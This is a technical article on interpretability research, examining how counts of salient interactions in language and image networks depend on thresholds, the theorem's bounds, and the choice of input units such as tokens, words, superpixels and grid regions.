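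These terms can reinforce or cancel each other. If "not" always stays visible in "not very good", two units remain, with effects of −1.0 for {good}, −0.1 for {very} and 0.7 for {very, good}. The strongest interaction in the original table, −3.0 between "not" and "good", is now included in the effect of "good", which has changed from 2.0 to −1.0. The strongest effect is now 1.0 in size instead of 3.0, so {very} has become salient at the 5 percent threshold without growing.

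This choice of units is realistic. Ren, Gao and colleagues used the stop-word list from the Python library NLTK, which includes "not", "no" and "very". These words can never be units under their rule, so the experiment can't find an interaction between "not" and another word.

Visible context can also reduce the count sharply. In a hypothetical 31-word prompt, every pair of words has an effect of 1 and no other set has any effect. If all the words are units, there are 465 equally strong interactions. If only ten are units and the other 21 stay visible as background, each unit has an effect of 21 by itself, 1 for each background word it pairs with. Each of the 45 pairs of units still has an effect of 1, which is 4.8 percent of the strongest effect and just under the threshold. The count is now 10, all single words, so the same model appears to do little more than add up separate contributions.

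Real prompts won't be this regular, but there is direct evidence that measured interactions depend on the fixed text. Qin and colleagues changed only the never-masked template around their multiple-choice questions, for instance by replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS". In one case the effect of {lay, eggs} went from 0.62 to 0.61, while that of {NOT, lay, eggs, dogs} went from 0.52 to −0.06. In their example questions, the effects of 60 to 80 percent of the salient interactions changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half, even when the model's answer stayed the same.

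The average of 29 to 51 therefore can't be scaled up to a whole sentence, and it isn't a count of interactions among tokens. Selecting a different ten words could also change it. Ren, Gao and colleagues mention choosing the units with the largest Shapley values instead. That would favor words that strongly affect the output, but they did not test its effect on the count.

### Three assumptions about the average score

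The theorem concerns the average gain ū(m), which is the average of v(T) − v(∅) over all sets T of m visible units. The theorem rests on three assumptions.

- Interactions with more than M units have no effect, where M is smaller than n.
- The average gain never falls as more units become visible.
- Masking does not reduce the average gain too abruptly. For any m′ ≤ m, ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p · ū(m), where p is a positive constant.

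Ren, Gao and colleagues defend the limit on order by pointing out that an interaction among 100 words would vanish if any one of them were masked. They regard such complex patterns as overfitting, in which a network memorizes details of its training data. In their experiments the limit M is 9 and the number of words n is 10, so the assumption excludes only the set of all ten words.

Even this weak version appears to fail on some sentences. If the first and third rows of the table cover the same sentences, they differ only in whether the ten-word set is included in the count. The gap of 0.33 for OPT-1.3B would then mean that this set was salient in about a third of the sentences, compared with 18 percent for LLaMA-7B and 3 percent for Aquila-7B.

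The constant p describes how well the prediction holds up when input units are masked. At p = 1, half of the units must preserve on average at least half of the full gain. Measured values of p averaged 1.18 for both OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B and 1.11 for Aquila-7B. At p = 1.18, five of ten words must preserve on average at least 44 percent of the gain, and a single word at least 7 percent.

These assumptions restrict the interactions because the average gain is itself a weighted sum of their effects. Let A(k) be the sum of all effects of order k, with their signs. A particular set of k units is fully visible in a fraction C(m,k)/C(n,k) of the masked inputs with m visible units, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k units from n. Adding over all orders gives

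ū(m) = Σ over k of [C(m,k) / C(n,k)] · A(k)

By assumption, the left side stays between 0 and m^p · ū(1), which limits the size of the sums A(k). Ren, Gao and colleagues conclude that A(k) grows no faster than roughly n^(p+δ), where δ is a correction that depends on the network. The number of possible sets grows as 2^n, which is much faster when p + δ is small.

### From summed strength to a bound on the count

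The last step turns this limit into a bound on the number of interactions. A signed sum can be small even when many effects are strong, because large positive and negative effects can cancel. The theorem therefore includes a factor η(k), the signed sum A(k) divided by the sum of the absolute effects of order k. It is 1 when all effects are positive and close to 0 when they nearly cancel.

Suppose R(k) effects of order k have a strength of at least τ. Together they contribute at least τ · R(k) to the sum of absolute effects, and the weaker ones can only add to it. Therefore

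τ · R(k) ≤ Σ |I(S)| = |A(k)| / |η(k)|

and dividing by τ gives

R(k) ≤ |A(k)| / (τ · |η(k)|)

For example, three effects of 3, −1 and 0.6 have a signed sum of 2.6, an absolute sum of 4.6 and an η of 0.57. At a threshold of 0.5, the bound on the count is 9.2, but the actual count is three. Halving the threshold doubles the bound to 18.4 and leaves the count unchanged.

For the language models, the average bounds were 197.84 for OPT-1.3B, 293.20 for LLaMA-7B and 184.23 for Aquila-7B. These are 18 to 29 percent of the 1,024 possible sets and about six to seven times the actual counts. Since each bound is proportional to 1/τ, lowering the threshold to 1 percent would multiply them by five, to 989, 1,466 and 921 respectively. The LLaMA-7B bound would then be uninformative because it exceeds the number of possible sets, and the other two would be hardly more informative.

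The counts could hardly have exceeded the bounds, although Ren, Gao and colleagues present the comparison between them as support for their theory. The inequality above uses none of the three assumptions and holds for any list of numbers, including the effects of an untrained network. The theorem's formula for A(k) is also an exact rewriting of that sum, so it leaves the bound unchanged. The comparison does show that the summed strength is modest. If the bounds come from the exact formula, all the effects of up to nine words add up to about 10 times the strongest one in OPT-1.3B, 15 times in LLaMA-7B and 9 times in Aquila-7B.

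The assumptions matter for a different claim, that the count grows slowly as the number of units increases. An experiment with ten units in every sentence can't test that claim. The theorem also leaves η unspecified. Computing η exactly requires every effect, and once those are known, the strong ones can be counted directly. Ren, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the bound becomes much higher when positive and negative effects nearly cancel.

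The theorem and the experiments also use different thresholds. In the theorem, τ is an absolute amount of output score, much smaller than the typical gain, whereas the language-model experiment uses the relative 5 percent threshold. This difference doesn't affect the inequality on a single sentence, which holds for any positive τ, but it complicates the claim about growth because the strongest effect can change with the number of units, as it did in the 31-word example.

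A five-layer network trained on tabular data about television news had 54.42 ± 36.81 salient interactions and an average bound of 229.11, measured with a threshold of 10 percent. At the 5 percent threshold used for the language models, its bound would be 458 and its count would be the same or higher. The last of the table's four columns is therefore not directly comparable with the other three, because it uses a stricter threshold.

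### Functions that are not sparse

Ren, Gao and colleagues argue that their conditions are common because classifiers often encounter partly hidden objects. A well-trained network should recognize an object more confidently as more of it becomes visible, and should not fail completely when part of it is missing. This reasoning does not depend on the network's architecture. They conclude that sparsity comes from the task, provided the task calls for smooth behavior on masked inputs. They also found few strong effects when they varied the size of image regions.

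They list five cases in which a network's interactions are not sparse. One is random noise in the output, which accumulates in the effects of large sets. Another is a score that depends only on whether the number of visible units is odd or even. Periodic functions, such as the sine of a sum of inputs, also produce many interactions. So do tasks that require the whole input, such as deciding whether a string of binary digits contains an odd number of ones. The fifth is an OR relation among many units, as when any one of several blue patches is enough to recognize the sky. With ten patches, this simple rule produces 1,023 AND effects of equal strength.

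To examine the binary-digit task, the researchers trained a small network on 1,000 strings of ten digits until it classified all of them correctly. The network's p was between about 9.9 and 19.7, compared with 0.9 to 1.5 for the language models. At a p of 9.9, the third assumption would allow the average gain to fall to 0.1 percent of its full value when half the digits are masked, so it places almost no restriction on the interactions.

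The odd-or-even function gives a sense of scale for the reported counts. If it has ten units and scores 1 when an odd number are visible, an interaction of order k has a strength of 2^(k−1), so the strongest is 512. Under an absolute threshold of 0.5, all 1,023 nonempty sets are salient. Under the 5 percent rule, only the 386 sets with six or more units are salient. The count is 176 at 10 percent and 848 at 1 percent. The relative threshold can thus exclude almost two thirds of a function's interactions even when none are negligible. The count of 386 is about 8 to 13 times the averages for the three language models, so on most sentences their interactions are much more concentrated than those of the odd-or-even function.

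### Counts for newer models

Later studies from the same group kept the limit of ten words or phrases but changed other settings. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, and Phi-4 on 100 sentences about subjects such as trade, public health and monetary policy. They chose the words and phrases by hand. They reported average interaction counts of 10.2 to 79.1, a range that also covers image and point-cloud networks. The counts include OR interactions, so those for language models are out of 2,048 candidates. The researchers saw no clear change in sparsity with model size.

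Their threshold is 2 percent of the average difference between the fully visible and fully masked scores. Unlike the 5 percent rule, it does not depend on the strongest interaction, so one dominant interaction in a sentence does not raise the threshold for the others.

Zhang and colleagues also revised the theory by keeping the condition that the average score rises and replacing the other two assumptions with a smoothness condition, under which the gain from one more visible unit can't change abruptly. The bound is still inversely proportional to the threshold and still depends on cancellation. Extreme cancellation was rare in their language models. The signed sums at each order retained on average 37.6 percent of the total absolute strength, and the share was above 10 percent for 96.6 percent of inputs.

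Lou and colleagues give a range of 50 to 150 interactions per prompt for language models, which is mostly above the 2024 averages. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* repeats this range when describing the earlier proof of sparsity. In their own experiments, Lou and colleagues tested models such as Qwen3-8B, LLaMA3-8B and Gemma-3-12B on 20 prompts from each of two text collections. For each prompt, they picked ten meaningful words at random, excluding articles, prepositions and conjunctions. When they compared pairs of models, they found 2 to 22 shared interactions and 58 to 78 that only one model had, for a total of 60 to 100 per model. They included OR interactions, so these counts don't show that newer models use more interactions than OPT-1.3B or LLaMA-7B. Testing that would require running the old and new models on the same sentences with the same ten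 words and the same threshold.

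## Words or tokens: what merging input units does to interactions

Language models process tokens, but studies that count their interactions usually take whole words or phrases as units. In *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025) give the example of "raining cats and dogs", which some researchers would divide into four words and others into the five tokens "rain", "-ing", "cats", "and" and "dogs". Zheng and colleagues point out that no division of an input is universally accepted, and that there is no theory for choosing between words and tokens for text.

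Tokenizers can split words into odd pieces. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023), which describes a software library for explaining models, gives the example of "spending" split into "sp" and "ending". Masking one token can also produce text that rarely occurs. If a prompt names a Florida city with "Palm" in its name, changing only that token gives a name that probably no city in Florida has. The library therefore lets users choose tokens, words, phrases or full sentences as units.

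When researchers switch from tokens to words, they merge the tokens within each word and mask or keep them together. The phrase about rain has 31 nonempty sets of tokens but only 15 nonempty sets of words. Researchers can use an exact rule to calculate the word effects from the token effects, without running the model again.

### The merging rule

Say that a set of tokens touches a word if it contains at least one of the word's tokens. The effect of a set of words is then the sum of the effects of all token sets that touch every word in it and no other word. For "raining" and "cats" this gives

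I(raining, cats) = I(rain, cats) + I(-ing, cats) + I(rain, -ing, cats)

and for any set U of merged units

I_merged(U) = Σ I(S), over all sets S that touch every unit in U and no others

The proof starts from the fact that unmasking the words in any set U gives the model the same text as unmasking all their tokens, so the score is the same at both levels. At the token level, this score is the sum of the effects of all token sets inside U. Grouping these token sets by the words their tokens belong to splits the sum into one subtotal for each set of words inside U. These subtotals add up to the right score for every U. Only Harsanyi effects do this, so the subtotals are the Harsanyi effects of the word sets. Kępczyński and Skibski (2025), in *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games*, prove the rule for a single merged group of players.

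Suppose "very good" becomes one unit in the "not very good" example. Its own effect is 0.1 + 2.0 + 0.6 = 2.7, which includes the former interaction between "very" and "good". Its interaction with "not" is −0.2 − 3.0 + 0.1 = −3.1. In the same way, any interaction between "rain" and "-ing" becomes part of the single-unit effect of "raining".

Merging can never raise the number of effects that are not exactly zero, because each token effect goes into exactly one word effect. It can't raise the highest order either, because a set of k tokens spans at most k words. The sum of the absolute effects falls if any combined effects cancel, even partly, and otherwise stays the same. All of this is also true of OR interactions if researchers keep the same split between AND and OR effects after merging.

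The rule requires that masking a word and masking all its tokens give the model the same input. Lou and colleagues meet this condition because they replace the embedding of every token in a masked word. Qin and colleagues replace the word with a special mask token. If a single mask token replaces a two-token word, the input is shorter than it would be with each token masked separately, and the word and token levels no longer share the same scores.

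### Why a thresholded count can fall or rise

The guarantee about nonzero effects does not hold for salient interactions, because merging changes both the effects and the threshold. The table shows two invented networks before and after merging units 1 and 2 into a single unit A. All unlisted effects are zero.

| | Effects | 5% threshold | Salient interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network, separate units | {1} = 2, {2} = 2, {3} = 1, {1,2} = 3, {1,3} = 1, {2,3} = 1 | 0.15 | 6 of 7 possible |
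| First network, merged | {A} = 7, {3} = 1, {A,3} = 2 | 0.35 | 3 of 3 possible |
| Second network, separate units | {1} = 10, {2} = −9.5, {3} = 0.4, {4} = 0.3 | 0.5 | 2 of 15 possible |
| Second network, merged | {A} = 0.5, {3} = 0.4, {4} = 0.3 | 0.025 | 3 of 7 possible |

In the first network, merging combines three effects into one of 7 and two others into one of 2, so the count falls from six to three. In the second, the two strongest effects nearly cancel when merged. The strongest effect is then 0.5 instead of 10, so the threshold also falls by a factor of 20, and units 3 and 4 become salient although their effects have not changed. The count rises from two to three even though the number of nonzero effects falls from four to three. Something similar could happen in a film review if "beautiful but boring" became a single unit.

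Merging input units can increase the number of interactions counted, even with an absolute threshold. If {1,3} and {2,3} each have an effect of 0.3, neither exceeds a threshold of 0.5, but merging units 1 and 2 combines them into one interaction of 0.6, which does.

Merging input units also lowers the maximum count. If Ren, Gao and colleagues had merged the ten words in their experiment into five two-word phrases, there would have been only 31 nonempty sets of phrases, so they could not have found an average of about 51 AND interactions for LLaMA-7B.

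Merging input units can reduce the number of salient interactions while increasing their share of the possible sets. Take a network with ten units in which every pair has an effect of 1 and no other set has any. It has 45 salient interactions, or 4 percent of the 1,023 possible sets. If the units are merged two at a time into five, each of the ten pairs of merged units has an effect of 4, and each merged unit alone has an effect of 1. The count falls to 15, but that is 48 percent of the 31 possible sets. The merged version is therefore sparser when measured by the number of interactions but much less sparse when measured by their share.

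### Word scores and the sum of token scores

The choice of units also affects explanations that give each unit a single score. Researchers often calculate scores for tokens but need them for larger units. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) adds up the scores of a word's tokens to compare words with brain scans. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages token scores to get sentence scores, and notes that one could mask whole sentences instead. These procedures can give different scores.

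Zheng and colleagues call such a disagreement a conflict of attributions. Their explanation starts from the Shapley value, which divides each interaction's effect equally among its units. For a group of units S, they define a score that draws only on interactions containing the whole group:

φ(S) = Σ over T ⊇ S of (|S| / |T|) · I(T)

In the first network of the table, units 1 and 2 each have a Shapley value of 4, for a total of 8. The group's score is only 3, which comes entirely from {1,2}. The missing 5 comes from {1}, {2}, {1,3} and {2,3}, which contain one member of the group but not the other. Zheng and colleagues conclude that interactions containing only part of a group cause the conflict. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) gives the same account.

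This is correct for the group score they define, but not for a unit that researchers actually merge. Once units 1 and 2 are merged, the Shapley value of the new unit is 7 plus half of 2, or 8. That equals the sum of the separate values, so the partial interactions cause no conflict here.

Kępczyński and Skibski's formula for merged groups shows when conflict arises. Suppose an interaction has t units, s of which belong to the group. Those s units together receive s/t of the interaction's effect if they are kept separate, and 1/(t − s + 1) if they are merged into one unit. The two shares differ only when the interaction includes at least two units from the group and at least one from outside it (1 < s < t).

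For a pair such as "rain" and "-ing", the disagreement therefore comes from interactions that contain both tokens and at least one other. In Zheng and colleagues' account, these interactions cause no conflict. If the only effect in "raining cats and dogs" is one of 5 among all five tokens, "rain" and "-ing" receive 1 each. When "raining" is a single input, the effect is divided among four words and "raining" receives 1.25. Adding the two token scores gives 2, which overstates the word's share by 60 percent.

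The two accounts differ because the scores measure different things. Kępczyński and Skibski distinguish scores for a group's total worth from scores for its synergy, which is what its members contribute by acting together. If a network adds up separate contributions, a group's total worth is the sum of its members' contributions and its synergy is zero. For AND interactions, Zheng and colleagues' formula is identical to one that Kępczyński and Skibski classify as a measure of synergy. This formula is better suited to testing whether units belong together than to scoring a word in place of its tokens.

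### Measuring whether a group acts as one unit

Merging does not change the count if every interaction contains either all of a merged group or none of it. No effects are then added together, so the strengths and the count stay the same at any threshold, and only the orders fall. A model that responds to "raining" only as a complete word would have the same number of interactions among tokens as among words. Its interaction for the whole phrase would be of order five among tokens and order four among words.

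Zheng and colleagues propose three measures of how close a group comes to this ideal. For a unit i in a group S, let W be the part of i's Shapley value that comes from interactions containing all of S, and P the part that comes from interactions containing i but not all of S.

- R(i) = |W| / (|W| + |P|), the weight of the whole-group part after positive and negative effects within each part have cancelled.
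- R′(i) is the corresponding share when every effect enters with its absolute value, so that nothing cancels.
- Q(S) applies the same idea to the group as a whole. It is the sum of (|S|/|T|) · |I(T)| over interactions T that contain all of S, divided by the sum of (|T∩S|/|T|) · |I(T)| over interactions that contain any part of it.

All three range from 0 to 1, and at 1 the group always acts as a whole. In "not very good", the pair "not" and "good" has a Q of 0.51, while "very good" has 0.15. The measures don't depend on grammar, and they are lower for a phrase whose words also have effects of their own. For the pair "not" and "good", R is 0.71 for "not" but 0.39 for "good", because "good" alone raises the score by 2.0.

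To test the measures, Zheng and colleagues trained networks to imitate 20 functions built from known AND terms, then evaluated three kinds of groups.

| How the true interactions overlap with the group | Average R | Average R′ | Average Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain all of it or none of it | 0.944 | 0.936 | 0.948 |
| Some contain all of it, others only part | 0.471 | 0.608 | 0.590 |
| Contain only part of it | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.013 |

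The measures separate the groups clearly. The separation mainly confirms that the networks learned the functions, since the researchers sorted the groups by the same kind of overlap that the measures quantify.

For text, they fine-tuned the language models BERT-large and LLaMA to classify film reviews, and selected ten words per sentence by hand. "Mesmerizing performances" had a Q of 0.743 in BERT-large and 0.746 in LLaMA. They chose "rivaling blair", which splits the film title "Blair Witch", as a poor group. Its Q in BERT-large was 0.425, with R values of 0.145 for "rivaling" and 0.250 for "blair".

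A Q of 0.425 is hard to interpret without a reference value. If all 1,023 effects among ten units were equally strong, so that no two units had any special connection, every pair would have a Q of 0.44. If only single units and pairs had effects, all equally strong, every pair would have a Q of 0.09. "Rivaling blair" could therefore be at chance level or well above it, depending on the orders of the other interactions. The reference value also changes with group size. With 1,023 equal effects, it falls from 0.44 for a pair to 0.20 for a group of three, so one can't compare the Q of a pair directly with that of a longer phrase.

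The result for "mesmerizing performances" is more convincing because 0.74 is far above both reference values. But about a quarter of the interaction strength assigned to these two words comes from interactions that contain only one of them. Merging the words would mix those effects with others and could change the count. The experiment also uses words as its smallest units, so it doesn't test whether a model treats "rain" and "-ing" as one unit.

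The measures gave similar results on images, where three regions showing a horse's head scored high and random groups of regions scored low. Zheng and colleagues also applied their group score to KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human. After it had played 40 moves against itself, professional players chose five white and five black stones as units. The other stones stayed on the board as a fixed background. The output score was the log-odds of a white win, adjusted for the difference in number between the white and black stones in view.

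The groups Zheng and colleagues examined included classical patterns marked by professionals and the sets with the strongest interactions in the network. Five expert players compared the network's groups with their own intuition. Groups of more than six stones were excluded because they were considered negligible and probably noise. Some of the remaining groups did not match human intuition, and the players said they had learned from them. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people judge a pattern by looking a few moves ahead, while the network has learned regularities from many games. If so, the groups that seem natural to people need not be the units a network uses, and the same may be true of words and phrases.

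### Comparisons of tokens, words and sentences

Several studies have compared explanations of text at different levels, mostly using scores for single units. *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (2020) identifies two problems with using words as units. Removing words produces text unlike what the model normally reads, and there are too many combinations of words to explore with a limited number of samples. Sentences also carry context, which can show that "worst" in a film review refers to the villain and not to the screenplay. However, words are easier to take in at a glance and may be preferable for short texts such as tweets.

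*More Than Words* (2021) directly compares tokens and sentences as input units for SHAP, a method for estimating Shapley values. With sentences, the scores varied less when the researchers repeated the calculation on the same input. People who saw sentence explanations also predicted the correct label of a text more accurately, in similar or less time. Part of the gain in stability is expected because there are fewer units. A text of ten sentences has 1,024 masked versions, while one of 200 words has about 10⁶⁰, so the same number of samples covers a far smaller share of the second text's versions.

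*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) combines levels by scoring large pieces such as paragraphs or sentences first and then phrases and words, which keeps the number of model runs proportional to the number of units. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users draw the boundaries themselves. Participants in its study found the resulting explanations more useful than those of two automatic methods, including the multi-level one. Usefulness to readers is a sensible reason to prefer a unit, but it doesn't show how many interactions a model has at that level.

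Two studies come closer to that question. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares single tokens, interactions between tokens, and interactions between spans (stretches of text). Masking the most important spans removes more text than masking the same number of tokens, which would make span explanations look more powerful, so the researchers mask equal numbers of tokens for all three types. This corrects for the amount of text removed but doesn't show how many interactions there are.

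*Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) measured how interactions between two tokens depend on their distance in the sentence's grammatical structure. Every statistically significant correlation was negative, which means that grammatically close tokens tended to interact more strongly. The pattern was stronger in models trained to fill in masked words than in those that predict the next word. If this pattern holds generally, merging words into phrases would turn many of the strongest interactions into single-unit effects. The count of interactions between units would then fall more than the total count, which includes single units.

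No study appears to have counted salient interactions, or compared their orders, for the same model and text using more than one type of input unit (tokens, words or phrases). Lou and colleagues, for example, give a range of 50 to 150 interactions without separating the three.

With the merging rule, comparing tokens and words would take fairly little computation. Suppose ten words consist of 14 tokens. Running the model on all 16,384 masked versions gives every token effect, and the results already include the 1,024 scores needed for the word effects. Researchers could calculate the counts for tokens, words and any chosen phrases from the same runs. Comparing tokens with whole sentences would involve far more units and therefore require a method such as *SPEX* (2025), which handles inputs of about 1,000 units, whereas earlier interaction methods could handle only about 20.

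## Image parts, patches and superpixels

Unlike text, which comes divided into words, an image has only its pixels, and there are too many of them for an exact calculation. A handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset is 28 by 28 pixels, so it has 2^784 masked versions, a number with 237 digits. Single pixels would also make poor units. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, point out that the information in an image usually lies in relationships between many pixels, so masking one of them is unlikely to change a network's output much.

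Researchers who calculate interactions in images therefore group the pixels into about ten regions and mask each region as a whole. The count of 20 to 80 interactions per input is based partly on images masked this way. Later counts also use this method, including those for MNIST and small color photographs in *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024).

### Hand-drawn parts and automatic regions

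Li and Zhang marked most of their regions by hand. In 50 photographs of faces they used nine parts: forehead, left eye, right eye, nose, left cheek, right cheek, mouth, chin and hair. In 20 photographs of birds they used eight: head, neck, throat, wing, tail, leg, belly and breast. In 100 images of the digit 3 they placed 3-by-3-pixel squares at key points of the digit.

The motorbike point clouds came with six labeled parts: gas tank, seat, handle, light, wheel and frame. Li and Zhang separated the front wheel from the back wheel and cut the frame into three, which gave nine units. They report results only for these nine, though the split would have allowed a direct test of how the choice of units affects the count. Each original part is a union of the finer ones, so the merging rule gives the 63 coarse effects from the 511 fine ones without another run of the network.

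Named parts make images comparable because a set such as {left eye, nose} means the same thing in every face. One can therefore check whether the set is salient in many faces, as Li and Zhang did with their dictionaries. But regions drawn by an algorithm have no names, and their shapes differ from image to image.

Automatically generated regions are usually superpixels, which are groups of neighboring pixels with similar colors. A common algorithm, SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering), spreads starting points evenly over the image and assigns each pixel to the nearby point that is closest in position and color. It then moves each point to the average position and color of its pixels, and repeats the assigning and moving until the points barely move.

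### What happens to the background

The nine facial parts don't cover the whole photograph. Li and Zhang left the background undivided to limit the computation. They faded it by different amounts between its original pixels and the baseline value, and averaged each effect over all strengths of the background:

I(S) = average over α from 0 to 1 of I(S, with background = α · original + (1 − α) · baseline)

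If the background were a tenth unit, a face would have 1,024 sets instead of 512, and all 512 new sets would contain the background. Li and Zhang's count cannot include any of these sets. The effect of the background alone instead becomes part of the score with all nine parts masked, which belongs to the empty set.

Averaging mixes the interactions between the background and the parts into the effects of the parts. If an effect changes linearly with α, the average for a set S is the effect of S plus half of its interaction with the background. Suppose the mouth raises the score by 1 when the background is masked and lowers it by 1 when the background is fully visible. If the background were a unit, {mouth} would have an effect of 1 and {mouth, background} an effect of −2. The average for {mouth} is 1 − 2/2 = 0, so the count includes neither effect.

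Averaging also changes the sum of the effects. If the log-odds of eyeglasses are 6 with the original background and 2 with the masked one, and change steadily in between, the effects add up to 4, the network's average score over faded versions of the photograph, rather than 6, its score on the photograph itself.

The omission probably matters most for the birds. Li and Zhang trained those networks to tell birds from crops of the surrounding scenery, so the networks learned to associate such scenery with the other class.

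In the MNIST digit images, eight to ten 3×3-pixel squares cover only 9 to 11 percent of the area. The rest counts as background, including most of the digit's strokes. Masked pixels become black, and the area around the digit is already black, so fading the background changes only those strokes.

Zhang and colleagues use a different procedure for 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images. They mask regions of a feature map, the grid of values that an early layer of the network computes from the image. After trimming the edges, they divide the map into a 5×5 grid of blocks and use the ten with the highest average activation as units. These ten cover about a third of the map in the ResNet networks and almost two fifths in VGG-16. The other 15 blocks stay visible in every run, so the measured effects include the units' interactions with them, as with the fixed words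 in a prompt.

In a separate experiment, they included the whole grid. Using all 25 blocks as units would have required more than 33 million runs per image, so they paired neighboring blocks to get 13 units, which required 8,192 runs. They used the resulting scores to test whether the average score rises smoothly as more units become visible. The scores would also have been enough to count AND interactions among regions covering the whole grid, but they report no such count.

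### The digit test and the superpixel test

Two experiments test whether sparsity comes from the choice of regions. Ren, Gao and colleagues enlarged the annotated squares on the MNIST digits from 3×3 pixels to 5×5 and 7×7. For each size, they plotted the interactions' normalized strength in descending order. They conclude that region size does not affect sparsity, and cite the experiment as support for their broader claim that their proof does not depend on the choice of units.

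The experiment is narrower than that claim. It kept the same number of squares at the same key points and enlarged each square from 9 to 49 pixels by adding pixels that had been background, without merging any squares. If the squares don't overlap, their share of the image rises from about a tenth to between 50 and 63 percent. It is reassuring that the curves remained steep after such a sizable change.

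However, Ren, Gao and colleagues give only curves, without counts at any threshold. Moderate changes in the count are hard to see on a curve. With nine units, 20 interactions take up 4 percent of the horizontal axis and 40 take up 8 percent, so the count could double and the plot would look much the same.

Li and Zhang used superpixels instead of hand-drawn parts. They divided face photographs with SLIC, treated each superpixel as a unit, and calculated interactions for two networks trained to detect eyeglasses, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. Most effects were again close to zero. Some of the strong interactions in ResNet-18 joined superpixels into recognizable patterns, such as half a face or two eyes. Li and Zhang describe the interactions as usually meaningful to people and transferable between images, and give examples.

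This is good evidence that strong effects can be few even when nobody has chosen meaningful parts, but it does not show that the count stays the same. Li and Zhang again give curves but no counts, and they don't state the number of superpixels. It was probably small, because 20 superpixels would already require more than a million runs per image. Only ResNet-18 allows a comparison with hand-drawn parts, since the other networks in their main experiment on faces were AlexNet and VGG-13. Even for that network, several things changed together. SLIC divides the whole photograph, so the units included background and had different boundaries, and their number and size may also have changed.

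### Moving a boundary or splitting a region

The size, number and boundaries of the regions can each change a count. Moving the boundaries can change it even when the number and size of the regions stay the same. Suppose a network recognizes eyeglasses from either lens, so that the score is 4 if at least one lens is visible and 0 otherwise. If the units are the left and right halves of the photograph, with one lens in each, there are three AND interactions, with effects of 4 for each half and −4 for the pair. If the units are the top and bottom halves and both lenses are in the top half, there is only one interaction, with an effect of 4 for the top half.

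The size of the units can also matter on its own. If the two units are small patches inside the lenses and the rest of each lens stays visible, masking the patches doesn't change the network's output. The interaction count is then zero, although the network still relies on the lenses.

Splitting regions into finer units is the change most likely to raise the count, but neither experiment did this. Suppose a network has one interaction among three facial parts, and someone cuts each part in two. The number of interactions among the six halves depends on what portion of each part must be visible for the original interaction to occur.

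| What the network needs from each part | AND interactions if one part is involved | AND interactions if three parts are involved |
|---|---|---|
| Both halves | 1 | 1 |
| Each half supplies half of the effect | 2 | 8 |
| Either half is enough | 3 | 27 |

The last row can be derived by writing a and b for the two halves of a part, each equal to 1 when visible and 0 when masked. "At least one half is visible" is then a + b − ab, which has three terms. Multiplying three such expressions, one for each part, gives 27 equally strong terms, so all 27 interactions are salient at any relative threshold below 100 percent. When the original three parts are the units, the three networks in the table are indistinguishable, and each has one interaction.

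Adding OR interactions reduces the three interactions for a single part to one, but no single AND or OR interaction can express "either half of the eye and either half of the nose". This case is realistic because a network that recognizes partly hidden objects will often need only some of each part. Ren, Gao and colleagues use this robustness to explain sparsity, but it could make the count rise sharply when someone divides the same image more finely.

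Testing this on real networks would be feasible. Cutting each of the nine facial parts in two gives 18 units and 262,144 masked versions of each face, or about 13 million runs for all 50 faces at one background strength. The same runs would also give the count for the original nine parts, by the merging rule. Pihlgren and Främling's study of image explanations used close to a billion runs.

### How segmentation changes explanations of single regions

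Independent research on how to divide images mostly concerns the importance of single regions, not interactions between them. Much of it uses LIME, which masks random combinations of regions and fits a linear model to the network's outputs. The linear model has one coefficient per region, which serves as that region's importance, and no interaction terms.

Pihlgren and Främling come closest to isolating the effect of where the boundaries fall. They compared a 7×7 grid with SLIC set to 49 starting points, so the number of regions was about the same. They combined these with several ways of choosing what to mask and of calculating importance, and tested more than 300 combinations on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with three networks. They scored each explanation by hiding pixels from least to most important, then from most to least important, and taking the difference in the network's average confidence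 between the two runs.

They conclude that segmentation significantly affects this score, whereas the formula for importance has little effect. With the largest random samples, 4,000 or 8,000 masked images per photograph, four formulas including LIME's scored between 24.0 and 25.8 percent. With 50 masked images per photograph, they scored between 6.8 and 16.0 percent, so the formula makes little difference only when there are enough masked images.

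The settings of a single algorithm can also matter. In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) used LIME to explain a network's decisions on 85 images of malaria-infected blood cells. They measured the overlap between the most important superpixel and an area people had marked, on a scale from 0 to 1. LIME's default algorithm, Quickshift, scored 0.52 with its original settings and 0.89 with tuned ones. SLIC scored 0.96 and another method 0.98. Because the researchers tuned the settings to maximize this overlap, the scores partly measure how well a superpixel can match the outline of a parasite.

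Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed recent comparison, in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*. They applied LIME to a ResNet-50 network that sorts scanned documents by type, and explained its decisions on invoices, budgets and forms using superpixels, plain grids and boxes around the text. The table shows how closely the rankings of regions agreed between repeated runs, and what share of the variance in the network's output LIME's linear model reproduced.

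| Regions | Rank correlation between runs | R² of the linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| Text boxes | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| Text boxes with a 4×4 grid around them | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| Text boxes with a 30×10 grid around them | 0.62 | 0.29 |

Telnoff and colleagues attribute the advantage of text boxes and coarse grids partly to a better match with document structure. The number of regions seems to matter more for agreement between runs. The 4×4 grid gave the most stable rankings even though it ignores the document's content, while text boxes with the finest grid did worse than SLIC. More regions mean more coefficients to estimate from the same number of samples.

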